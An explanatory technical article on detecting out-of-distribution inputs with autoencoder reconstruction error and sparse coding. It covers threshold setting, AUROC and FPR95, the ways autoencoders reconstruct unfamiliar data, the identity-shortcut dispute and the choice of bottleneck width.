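# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error and sparse coding

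## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by trying to reconstruct them

Reconstruction-based novelty detection methods recognise inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A neural network learns to compress familiar examples and rebuild them. It then does the same with each new input, and the size of the error serves as a measure of how unfamiliar the input is. The approach dates from the 1990s and belongs to the wider field of out-of-distribution detection, where "distribution" is the statistical term for the source that generates a body of data.

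### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually train and test a model on data from one source and assume that later inputs will come from the same source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists ways this assumption fails for vehicles and robots. A camera may start to blur, fog may be thicker than the designers anticipated, or someone may import a car designed for American roads into Britain. A sign detector developed for European cars may encounter a Chinese traffic sign.

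A standard image classifier cannot reject such an input. It divides a total probability of one among the classes on its list, so one of them always gets the highest probability. Training also tends to inflate that probability. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes this to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, combined with training labels that are exactly zero or one. Together they push predicted probabilities towards 1.0 without accounting for the predictions that turn out wrong.

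Image classifiers can assign seemingly arbitrary labels to unfamiliar images. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, on microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian art of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet has no class for either subject, and the classifiers scattered both kinds of picture across many unrelated labels.

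Known, or in-distribution, data come from the same source as the training set. Novel, or out-of-distribution, data come from a different source or class, and a detector should flag them. Semantic shift is a change in what an image shows, such as a new type of traffic sign. Covariate shift is a change in how an image looks while its subject stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. If *x* is the image and *y* is its label, covariate shift changes *p*(*x*) but not *p*(*y* | *x*), while semantic shift changes the labels themselves by introducing classes that the training set lacked.

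Either shift can be small or large. Small semantic shifts are generally harder to detect because the new classes overlap in meaning with the old ones, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). A reconstruction error is a single number, so it cannot show by itself whether a strange subject or strange lighting raised it.

### The autoencoder and the premise

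An autoencoder is two networks in series. The encoder *f* turns an input *x*, a list of *n* numbers such as pixel brightnesses, into a list of *m* numbers, *z* = *f*(*x*), called the latent code. The decoder *g* turns the code back into *n* numbers, x̂ = *g*(*z*). The reconstruction error is usually the mean squared difference between what went in and what came out:

e(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

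Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average of this error over the training set. It needs no labels, since each input is its own target.

In the basic design *m* is much smaller than *n*, and the narrow layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. Such networks can be tiny, like the one in *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana* (2026), which compresses nine numbers into four. The narrowness matters because an autoencoder with a code as wide as its input can simply learn to copy, as Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. It would then reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, so the error wouldn't help tell them apart.

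A simple example shows why a bottleneck might expose a novel input. Suppose every known input is a pair of equal numbers: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. One number is enough to describe each pair, so a code of width one loses nothing. The best linear autoencoder stores a pair's position along the diagonal and returns the nearest point on it. It reconstructs the known pair (3, 3) with an error of 0, but it reconstructs the novel pair (3, −1) as (1, 1), with an error of (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The error arises because the novel pair differs from the known data in the one direction that the bottleneck discards. The autoencoder would also reconstruct (100, 100) exactly, however far it lies from the training examples, which is called outlier reconstruction. The same reasoning applies to photographs, except that the diagonal becomes a curved surface in a space of many thousands of dimensions.

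The method assumes that a network trained only on known data will reconstruct novel inputs with higher error than known ones. This is an empirical claim, and training does not guarantee it. The loss is computed only on known inputs and, as Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, does not limit what else the network can reconstruct. They say the assumption is not generally reliable.

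Even if unfamiliar inputs have higher reconstruction errors on average, the error can still be an unreliable way to identify individual ones. Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on handwritten zeros and found that some other digits had lower errors than at least 48% of the zeros in the test set. Any threshold low enough to flag those digits would also flag nearly half the zeros.

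### Early history

Autoencoders began as a tool for compression. In *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, Bourlard and Kamp (1988) studied networks that reproduce their own input, then known as auto-associative. According to Bourlard's later retrospective, *Autoencoders reloaded*, the result was that an autoencoder with a single hidden layer can at best match principal component analysis, the classical method that keeps the straight-line directions along which data vary most, even if the hidden layer is nonlinear. The diagonal in the toy case above is a principal component, so that case is about as much as such a network can do. Following a curved surface takes more layers.

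A few years later, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) used reconstruction to detect unfamiliar inputs in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*. Their system, Hippo, learned to reconstruct only the positive examples of a category. It then classified inputs it reconstructed well as positive and those it reconstructed badly as negative. Japkowicz's follow-up paper, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, reports that the method beat an ordinary supervised network on two of three real-world problems and equalled it on the other.

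Also in 1995, Hanson, Kuhn and Santoso, with colleagues at Siemens Corporate Research, trained an autoencoder on spectra from a healthy electric motor. In laboratory tests, its reconstruction error stayed small for healthy motors and rose for a faulty one. The method suits motors well because a factory can record plenty of data from healthy ones, while examples of each possible failure are scarce.

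### Setting the threshold

To set the detector's threshold, the developer trains the autoencoder on known data and then measures its reconstruction error on other known data held back from training. The threshold is a high percentile of those errors, say the 95th. In use, the detector flags every input whose error exceeds the threshold.

A variant that needs less data takes the percentile from the training errors themselves. Feeney and Hughes (2021), in *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization*, credit it to Richter and Roy's 2017 work on visual navigation. However, a network tends to reconstruct its training examples a little better than new ones. When it does, the threshold is too low and the false alarm rate is higher than intended.

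Setting the threshold with held-out data does guarantee a false alarm rate. Suppose a developer measures the errors of 999 held-out known inputs and sets the threshold at the 950th smallest. These values divide the range of possible errors into 1,000 intervals, and, ties aside, the error of a new known input is equally likely to fall into any of them. Fifty of the intervals lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, averaged over the held-out sets that the developer might have drawn. This is true for any distribution of errors, provided the new input comes from the same source as the held-out data, which is no longer the case if, for example, the camera slowly fogs over.

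The threshold guarantees only the false-alarm rate; the detection rate could be 99% or 1%, because no novel inputs were used to set the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 5% also doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are genuine. If ten inputs in 10,000 are novel, the detector will raise about 500 false alarms and at most ten true ones. A percentile threshold can also fix the number of alarms in advance. The network in *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana* flags observations above the 90th percentile of error, so it marks about a tenth of all observations as anomalous whether or not anything unusual happened.

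### AUROC and FPR95

To measure detection, researchers need a test set with both known and novel inputs. Suppose three known images have errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and three novel images have errors of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09. Comparing each novel image with each known one gives nine pairs.

| | Novel, 0.04 | Novel, 0.07 | Novel, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 0.01 | novel higher | novel higher | novel higher |
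| Known, 0.02 | novel higher | novel higher | novel higher |
| Known, 0.05 | **known higher** | novel higher | novel higher |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half, so here it is 8/9, or about 0.89. It equals the chance that a random novel input scores as more unusual than a random known one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, and the network tends to rebuild novel inputs better than known ones.

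FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of known inputs. It is the share of novel inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only three known images, the detector must accept all three to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.05. The novel image at 0.04 is therefore accepted too, and FPR95 is 1/3.

AUROC and FPR95 can respond differently to the same change in errors. If the largest error on a known image rises from 0.05 to 0.08, two comparisons are in the wrong order and AUROC falls to 7/9, about 0.78. FPR95 doubles to 2/3, because that one image raises the threshold above the errors of two of the three novel images. In a test set of thousands, a single badly rebuilt image hardly matters, because the worst-rebuilt 5% of known images fall above the threshold however large their errors are. But if a tenth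 of the known images are rebuilt badly, the threshold falls among their errors and rises in the same way.

Some papers reverse the definition of the second measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), for example, sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous readings and reports the share of normal readings that trigger an alarm. In the altered example, this gives 1/3 where the definition above gives 2/3, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each uses.

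A detector can be good at ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones and still raise an alarm late. Mittag and colleagues injected faults into a simulated lunar lander and compared eight detectors. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.874, was a model that predicts the lander's next state. But its threshold was its highest error on held-out normal data, and on average it first raised an alarm 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334.

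### The two usual tests

One common test is to train on some classes from a dataset and treat the rest as novel. Much of the early work uses MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Feeney and Hughes trained on the digits 0 to 4 and treated 5 to 9 as novel. Denouden and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and treated the other nine as novel. Since all the images share a format and a source, the test comes close to isolating semantic shift.

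Reconstruction error's results can vary widely with the choice of known class. In experiments by Denouden and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.999 with 1 as the known digit and 0.778 with 8. The false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate rose from 0.004 to 0.998, and a detector with a rate of 0.998 is useless at that setting, whichever class counts as positive. These are best-case figures, because the comparison uses the bottleneck width that worked best for each digit. With 2 as the known digit, AUROC was 0.900 at a width of 4 and 0.652 at the widest setting.

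The alternative is to take the known and novel data from different datasets. *probly* (2026) uses a typical current set-up, with ImageNet as the known data, SSB-hard and NINCO as near novel data, and iNaturalist and Textures as far novel data. AUROC is averaged separately for near and far. The scores tested there measure a classifier's uncertainty, but the same protocol works for reconstruction errors.

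Tests of this kind are closer to what a deployed system might encounter, but their results are harder to interpret. Two datasets can differ in subject, camera, framing and background all at once. They can also differ in how complex their images are, which itself affects reconstruction error. Any of these differences may contribute to a high AUROC.

### Where the premise is in use

One active area of research on reconstruction error is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. An agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour tends to overrate actions that the record does not contain. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add noise to a proposed action, restore it with a denoising network, and treat a large difference from the original as a sign that the action is unfamiliar. They set the threshold for a large difference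 at a percentile of the errors on the training data.

In the lunar-lander benchmark, a plain autoencoder did less well, placing fifth of the eight detectors with a mean AUROC of 0.705. Its false-positive rate, as Mittag and colleagues define it, varied widely, from 0.033 on its best fault to 0.949 on its worst, which is no better than guessing.

Results in 3D vision are much stronger. *Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) builds a 3D model from a single photograph and uses the error of a quick first reconstruction to decide whether the photograph needs minutes of further optimisation. That check takes about 0.3 seconds and separates familiar from unfamiliar camera conditions with an AUROC between 0.961 and 0.997. These unfamiliar conditions are covariate shifts, such as the same kinds of vases and fire hydrants seen from odd angles. The threshold comes from five familiar and five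 unfamiliar objects, so it depends on later unfamiliar inputs resembling the five unfamiliar ones.

Other recent work changes what the network reconstructs. In *MaRS* (2026), the autoencoder reconstructs the internal features of a large pre-trained model instead of pixels. In *J-PLUS* (2026), it reconstructs measurements of the light from astronomical sources through a set of filters, and the sources with the largest errors become candidates for closer study. Noise can also cause large reconstruction errors, and the training did not account for it, but for most of the flagged sources the measurement error was smaller than the reconstruction error.

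## What an autoencoder can reconstruct beyond its training data

There are two good reasons to expect an autoencoder to reconstruct novel data badly. First, training minimizes the average error over known inputs, so it favours accuracy where those inputs are dense and does not reward accuracy where there are none. Second, a narrow code prevents the autoencoder from copying every input. If the code holds *m* numbers, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most *m* dimensions. For a 28-by-28-pixel digit and a code of 16 numbers, that is at most 16 dimensions out of 784. Almost every conceivable image lies off this surface, so the decoder cannot reproduce it exactly.

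Tests on images of random pixels support this argument. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) trained autoencoders on the MNIST digits with codes of 2 to 19 numbers and gave them random pixels. The autoencoders with the narrowest codes often returned something that looked like a digit. Those with wider codes returned "generalized characters", which look handwritten but belong to no class, and the shapes changed with the code width and the random starting weights. The outputs look nothing like the input noise, so the reconstruction errors are large. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) found that ordinary autoencoders trained on digits or small photographs separated noise from known images with an AUROC of 1.0.

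Noise is an easy case, however. To detect unfamiliar inputs in general, the error must be high wherever known data are rare. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) formalizes this condition: every input whose probability density under the training data is below some level must have an error above some threshold. Ordinary training does not enforce this. A narrow code makes the decoder's surface thin, but the surface may extend well beyond the known data, and the autoencoder may reconstruct any input on that part of it.

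### The linear case

Principal component analysis shows this exactly. Suppose the data have been shifted so that their mean is zero. The method finds *m* perpendicular directions of length one, v₁ to vₘ, along which the data vary most. The code of an input *x* is its position along each direction, and the reconstruction adds these positions up again:

zₖ = vₖ · x,  x̂ = z₁v₁ + … + zₘvₘ

The reconstruction x̂ is the closest point to *x* on the flat subspace that the directions span, and the remainder x − x̂ is perpendicular to that subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem,

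|x|² = |x̂|² + |x − x̂|²

The left-hand side is fixed when summed over the training set, so maximizing the variance kept is the same as minimizing the total error. For a single input, the error is its squared distance to the subspace, so its position along the subspace doesn't affect the error.

For the known pairs of equal numbers in the earlier example, the one direction to keep is v = (1, 1)/√2. The point (3, 1) has the code (3 + 1)/√2 = 2√2, which decodes to (2, 2). The difference is (1, −1), so the squared error is 2, or 1 if averaged over the two coordinates. The point (100, 100) has the code 100√2 and, as before, an error of zero. If the known points scatter a little around the line, the detector can even rate (100, 100) as more familiar than a known point such as (2.1, 1.9), which has a squared error of 0.02. The code for (100, 100) is still far from all the known codes, so some detectors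 also measure how far an input's code is from the known ones.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove the general version, building on Bourlard and Kamp (1988). The decoder returns any point a = c₁v₁ + … + cₘvₘ unchanged, because the directions are perpendicular and of length one, which gives vₖ · a = cₖ. The coefficients can be arbitrarily large, so a point can start at the outer edge of the projected data and keep moving outwards along the subspace. Its distance to the nearest training point then grows without limit while the error stays at zero.

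The same is true of a linear autoencoder, which multiplies the input by one matrix to get the code and by another to decode it. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that such a network, once fully trained, uses the same subspace as principal component analysis. It may store the position in that subspace in different units or along rotated axes, but the decoder undoes the change. In the example, the encoder could store the sum x₁ + x₂ and the decoder could return half of it for each coordinate. The point (3, 1) would have the code 4 instead of 2√2 and still be reconstructed as (2, 2). Extra linear layers make no difference, because a series of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one. Constant terms make no difference either, because they only subtract the mean, as Bouman and Heskes show.

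For photographs, the subspace consists roughly of images without fine detail. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues derive this in *Neural Image Compression* (2023) by assuming that the principal components of natural images are roughly patterns of a single spatial frequency, and that lower frequencies account for more variance. A linear autoencoder then keeps every frequency up to about √(m/πK) cycles across the picture, where *m* is the length of the code and *K* is the number of colour channels. With three channels and a code of 3,000 numbers, the cut-off is about 18 cycles. The autoencoder would reconstruct any picture without finer detail than that, whatever the picture showed.

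Lieberman and colleagues also tested non-linear networks trained to compress photographs. The networks reconstructed photographs with a simulated glass blur better than clean ones, and photographs with added high-frequency noise much worse. The standard JPEG and JPEG 2000 formats showed the same pattern, so it is not specific to learned compression. The networks were also trained to keep file sizes down and were not built as detectors. But if a detector behaved the same way, its alarm score would fall rather than rise when a camera went out of focus, which is one of the faults that Hodge and colleagues list.

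### Non-linear networks outside the data

A non-linear autoencoder can follow a curved surface, but that surface may extend past the data. Most current networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network acts as a linear function plus a constant. Far enough out in any direction, no more units switch. Bouman and Heskes suggest that this may already happen at the edge of the data. Beyond that point, the network's output continues in a straight line, so the network can reconstruct distant inputs as a linear autoencoder does.

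An autoencoder with a single hidden unit can reconstruct inputs far outside its training data. Suppose the known pairs lie on the line x₁ = x₂ between (1, 1) and (3, 3), the encoder computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the decoder returns (h/2, h/2). This network reconstructs the known pairs exactly, and also (100, 100). But for (−100, −100), h is 0, so the network returns (0, 0), with a squared error of 20,000. Its reconstruction error therefore detects extreme inputs on the negative side of the line but misses them on the positive side.

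Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders, each with a one-number code, on two-dimensional points and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. When the training data formed a single round cluster, a ReLU network reconstructed points well outside it almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the cluster covered. When the data followed a parabola, the regions of near-perfect reconstruction outside the data were even larger, and they also appeared with a deeper network that could fit the curve better. These regions may not extend indefinitely, because the encoder and decoder may not match exactly far from the data.

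Sigmoid units work better for detecting inputs far from the training data. A sigmoid maps any input to a value between 0 and 1, leveling off at both ends. If the decoder's output is a weighted sum of such units, that output is bounded, so any input far enough away must have a large error. In Bouman and Heskes's test with one cluster, the sigmoid network's low-error region ended where the data did. However, deep sigmoid networks are hard to train because the gradients used to adjust the weights shrink as they pass back through the layers.

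The sigmoid's limited range seems to explain the difference better than its smoothness, which is the explanation Bouman and Heskes give. Softplus is a smooth function without the ReLU's kink, but for large inputs it also rises in a straight line, so it should have much the same problem as the ReLU. Image autoencoders often use ReLUs in most layers and a sigmoid at the end. The sigmoid keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but it does not stop the autoencoder from reconstructing unfamiliar shapes.

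### Between two clusters

Low errors can also occur in gaps within the known data. When Bouman and Heskes trained a ReLU network on two separate clusters, it reconstructed points in an area between them well. The sigmoid network also had a band of low error between the clusters, running across the line joining them. No point in that band had a lower error than every known point, but a substantial part of the band had lower errors than many known points.

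Yoon and colleagues found the same thing with two clusters and a code of one number. Some points halfway between the clusters had smaller errors than some known points. They attribute this to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. As the code increases, the decoder's output traces a curve through the plane. The curve has to reach both clusters, and because it has no breaks, it must also cross the gap between them. If the encoder assigns a point on the curve in this gap to the matching code, the autoencoder reconstructs it accurately. Training doesn't penalize this because no training points lie in the gap.

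Distance from the centre of the data is therefore a poor guide to where the error will be high. In this example, the point halfway between the clusters is close to the average of all the data. Yoon and colleagues cite Tong and others, who noted that autoencoders tend to reconstruct outliers near the mean.

### Searching a two-number code for images

To test whether image autoencoders have the same problem, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on a few MNIST digits, with a code of only two numbers so that they could plot every code as a point on a plane. For each point on a grid, they decoded the two numbers into an image, put the image back through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

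With 4, 5 and 7 as the known digits, the map had a low-error area outside the known digits' region. One image from this area shared some features with the known digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. (These errors cannot be averages over pixels with values between 0 and 1, since such an average is at most 1, so only their relative sizes are informative.) With 0 and 1 as the known digits, there was a very small low-error area where the two classes met. An image from there, a mixture of a 0 and a 1, had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

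Bouman and Heskes found these images by searching among decoded images, which are easier to reconstruct than real digits. The decoder can produce a decoded image exactly, so the encoder only has to recover its code. A real handwritten digit always has some reconstruction error because it has details that a two-number code cannot capture. The experiment therefore shows that the detector would accept some non-digits, but not that a camera or scanner would often produce them. Such images matter more if someone is trying to evade the detector, because an attacker can search for them too.

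In the network trained on 0 and 1, one low-error area at the edge of the 1s held few training images but decoded to a legitimate digit, a 1 drawn at an unusual slant. A good detector should accept that image, so the low error there was not a fault. The network had generalized beyond its training images, as it also did with the non-digits.

The effect also varied with the choice of digits and with the random seed that set the initial weights. In some runs Bouman and Heskes could not easily find any such images, and in others the low-error areas disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. They recommend that developers search a trained autoencoder for such images before relying on it. Searching over a grid is enough when the code has two numbers, and for wider codes they suggest using optimization to find low-error images directly. Finding none would not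 prove that the detector is safe.

### Reconstructing new images from known parts

An autoencoder may also reconstruct a novel image because it has already learned all the image's parts. Yoon and colleagues trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the tenth as novel, repeating the test for each digit. The ordinary autoencoder's AUROC was as follows.

| Held-out digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
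|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.819 | **0.131** | 0.843 | 0.734 | 0.661 | 0.755 | 0.844 | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.537 |

The detector performs close to chance on 7 and 9. On 1 it ranks the digits in the wrong order, with a random 1 getting a lower reconstruction error than a random known digit about 87% of the time. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network builds these digits from strokes it learned from other digits. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

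This would also explain why the result changes so much when the known and unfamiliar digits are swapped. In Denouden and colleagues' tests, where each network learned a single digit, unfamiliar digits were easiest to detect when the known digit was 1. A network trained only on 1s has never had to reconstruct a loop or a corner, while one trained on all the other digits has reconstructed many straight strokes. Recombination may not fully explain the result for the 1, because it is also the simplest digit, with few bright pixels to get wrong. The 9 is therefore better evidence for recombination.

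Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and tested it as a detector on images that were clearly wrong as a whole but made of familiar parts. When they blacked out the top or bottom half of each digit, the AUROC was 0.523. When they joined the top of one digit to the bottom of a different one, with a blank strip in between, it was 0.761. The AUROC was 0.885 for characters from other alphabets, taken from the Omniglot dataset, and almost perfect for pictures of clothing. The detector did worse when the local strokes were closer to those of the known digits.

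According to Yoon and colleagues, the network seems to reconstruct each part of an image separately, regardless of whether the parts belong together. This is useful for compression, because the network can handle combinations it has never seen, but it is a problem for a detector when only the combination is new. A bicycle with its wheels in the wrong place, for example, could have a low error. Semantic shifts often involve new combinations of this kind, since new classes tend to share edges, textures and parts with old ones.

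The network's architecture alone does not force it to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. Yoon and colleagues' normalized autoencoder has the same architecture but also learns to raise its error on images it generates. It scored 0.919 on the held-out digit 1 and 0.934 on the held-out 9.

### The dispute over the identity shortcut

Another explanation for low errors on novel inputs is that the network learns to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut"; other papers call it the "identity shortcut". The paper uses MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products and materials in 15 categories, where the task is to find defects. Its networks reconstruct features rather than pixels. Features are the internal numbers that a pre-trained image classifier computes from a photograph.

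You et al. trained three types of network on all 15 categories together and measured defect detection every ten passes through the training data. The AUROC rose to a peak and then fell sharply, even though the training error kept shrinking. Images decoded from the reconstructed features showed that the networks were reproducing the defects as well. The researchers explain this using a single layer that computes y = xW + b. Training pushes *y* towards *x*, most easily by moving the matrix *W* towards the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and *b* towards zero. The layer will then copy a defect as accurately as an intact surface.

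The problem was worse when one network had to handle many categories. When You and colleagues trained the simplest of the three networks separately on each category, detection kept improving as the training error fell. When they trained it on all the categories together, it reached a lower training error but was much worse at detecting defects. Their explanation is that copying the input is far easier than learning what 15 different kinds of product look like.

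An experiment with a transformer, a network in which each position in the image can draw on information from the others, supports this diagnosis. You et al. blocked each position from using its own features or those of its neighbours, so the network could no longer copy them directly. This change alone raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.961.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that blaming the shortcut is a mistake, because a small enough code makes copying impossible. Their proof concerns the linear layer before the code, which reduces *D* numbers to *m*, and the linear layer after it, which expands them to *D* again. For the two layers to copy every input, the product of their weight matrices must equal the *D*-by-*D* identity matrix. That gives D² equations in 2Dm unknowns, and Cai and colleagues conclude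 there is no solution if *m* is less than D/2.

The conclusion is right, but counting equations and unknowns is not enough to prove it. The product of the two matrices has rank at most *m*, while the identity matrix has rank *D*, so two linear layers cannot copy every input if the code is at all narrower than *D*. It doesn't have to be less than half as wide. Cai and colleagues also found that even their widest autoencoders did not copy inputs exactly. On chest X-rays, the average error was lowest for healthy training images, higher for healthy test images and highest for diseased images.

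Both papers can be right, because they studied very different networks. The three networks in You et al. reduced 272 features to 256 at each position in the image. Two of them had no narrower layer after that. The third, a convolutional network, narrowed to 128, still almost half the original number. In their main test, Cai et al. compressed images of 4,096 pixels into codes of between 1 and 128 numbers. There is a real risk that networks as wide as You et al.'s will come close to copying their inputs, which networks as narrow as Cai et al.'s cannot do.

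Even an autoencoder that cannot copy every input can reconstruct some unfamiliar ones well. Bouman and Heskes chose a code of two numbers so that their MNIST autoencoder could not copy everything, and it still reconstructed non-digits almost perfectly. They take this as proof that copying is not the cause of such failures. Their result does prove that the failures can occur without copying, but it doesn't show whether You and colleagues' much wider networks were copying. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder, also trained on digits, was not copying everything either, since it failed to reconstruct a shirt, yet it reconstructed a blank image and fragments of digits. Cai and colleagues themselves accept that a network with a narrow code can still reconstruct some diseased areas because it generalizes.

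*Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) finds the shortcut in a toy dataset with a single class, so it does not require many classes. The paper argues that training on several classes causes a separate problem, interference between the classes, which curing the shortcut does not remove. *BoRAD* (2026) similarly distinguishes copying an input from reconstructing it with patterns from the wrong category. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still calls the shortcut a fundamental challenge for reconstruction-based methods. Yamaç and colleagues write that researchers still do not understand well enough what causes these failures or when the method is reliable.

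### How wide the bottleneck should be

If the code is too narrow, the autoencoder reconstructs even known images badly, and these errors hide the errors that novelty causes. If it is too wide, the code has room for details that no known image has. The best width is in between. The table shows the AUROC at different widths in five tests. In the first, by Yoon and colleagues, the novel images are 9s and the known ones are the other digits. In the other four, by Cai and colleagues, the known images are healthy chest X-rays or brain scans and the novel ones show disease.

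| Code width | Digit 9 | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Brain scans (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| 4 | 0.748 | **0.729** | **0.613** | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 8 | **0.825** | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | **0.826** |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.628 | 0.525 | **0.871** | 0.821 |
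| 64 | 0.506 | 0.607 | 0.490 | 0.868 | 0.813 |
| 128 | 0.546 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |

The effect of choosing the wrong width varies. For the digit 9, doubling the width from 8 to 16 removes most of the detector's advantage over guessing. For the Brain Tumor scans, any width from 16 to 128 works about equally well, but a width of 1 or 2 reverses the ranking.

Cai and colleagues explain the best code width in terms of entropy, the average amount of information needed to describe an item from a source. They treat a diseased image as a healthy one with a lesion added. Ideally, the code should hold all the information that distinguishes one healthy image from another and none about the lesion, so its entropy should match that of the healthy images. Healthy brain scans vary more than healthy chest X-rays, which they argue is why brain scans need wider codes.

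The explanation fits the results, but Cai and colleagues did not measure the entropy of the healthy images. They inferred which images hold more information partly from the code widths that worked best. Even a code that holds the right amount of information may not exclude lesions, because a lesion that resembles some healthy variation can use the same part of the code, however narrow the code is.

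It is also unclear how to find the best width in practice. Cai and colleagues chose theirs from the test results, using the diseased images that the detector was supposed to find, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They report that a plain autoencoder with a width chosen this way beats three more elaborate designs on all four datasets, but they fixed the width of the other designs at 16. On the RSNA X-rays, a plain autoencoder of that width scored 0.675, slightly below all three.

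Choosing the width with a different set of novel images is fairer, but it may not find the best width. Yoon and colleagues used plain grey images to choose it in their main test, where the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.537 on the held-out 9. The table shows that a width of 8 could have given 0.825. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detection methods for medical images, finds that adjusting the width is the most effective way to control what the code holds, but that the problem of choosing it without test results is still unsolved.

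A developer also cannot choose the best width from the error on known images. On the RSNA X-rays, Cai and colleagues found that this error kept falling until the code was about 512 numbers wide, more than a hundred times wider than the code that detected disease best.

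## Sparse coding with a learned dictionary

A bottleneck gives every input the same few directions to work with. Sparse coding offers more directions than the input has dimensions but lets each input use only a few of them. The directions are the atoms of a dictionary, and the model approximates an input *x* as a weighted sum of atoms:

x ≈ Da = a₁d₁ + … + aₚdₚ

If *x* holds *n* numbers, *D* is a table with *n* rows and *p* columns, and each column is an atom of length one. Usually *p* is larger than *n*, so the list of coefficients *a* is longer than the input. An ordinary autoencoder with a code that wide could copy its input. Here, only the requirement that nearly all the coefficients be zero prevents copying.

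Boracchi, Carrera and Wohlberg (2014), in *Novelty Detection in Images by Sparse Representations*, code patches of 15 by 15 pixels with a dictionary of 900 atoms. One version of their detector uses at most four atoms per patch. Any four atoms span a four-dimensional subspace, which gives about 27 billion possible subspaces. The reconstruction error is the distance from the patch to the nearest of these, whereas principal component analysis uses only one subspace. Each subspace is still unbounded, so outlier reconstruction occurs as it does in a linear autoencoder.

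### Two ways to keep the code sparse

One way is to set a limit *L* on the number of atoms and find the code with the smallest error:

minimize |x − Da|², with at most L non-zero coefficients

The other is to charge for the size of the coefficients, using the sum of their absolute values, known as the L1 norm:

minimize ½|x − Da|² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₚ|)

The constant λ sets the price. A higher λ gives a sparser code and a larger error.

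When the atoms are perpendicular, the solution is simple enough to show why the L1 penalty makes some coefficients exactly zero instead of just small. Each coefficient is the input's position along the atom, dₖ · x, moved towards zero by λ, or exactly zero if the position is already closer to zero than λ. With λ = 0.3, positions of 3 and 0.2 become coefficients of 2.7 and 0. The penalty removes the weak atom but also shrinks the strong one, which adds a little error even for a perfectly familiar input.

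A limit on the number of atoms is easier to interpret but makes the problem much harder to solve. An exact solver might have to try billions of combinations for every patch, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means no efficient method for it is known. The L1 problem is convex, so a solver that can no longer improve its answer has found the best one.

### A greedy solver

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a common approximate method for the version with a limit. It chooses one atom at a time:

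1. Set the residual *r* equal to the input *x*.
2. Find the atom that best matches the residual, which is the one with the largest |dₖ · r|, and add it to the chosen atoms.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms together by least squares, and set *r* to the part of *x* that they do not explain.
4. Stop if there are *L* atoms or if *r* is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

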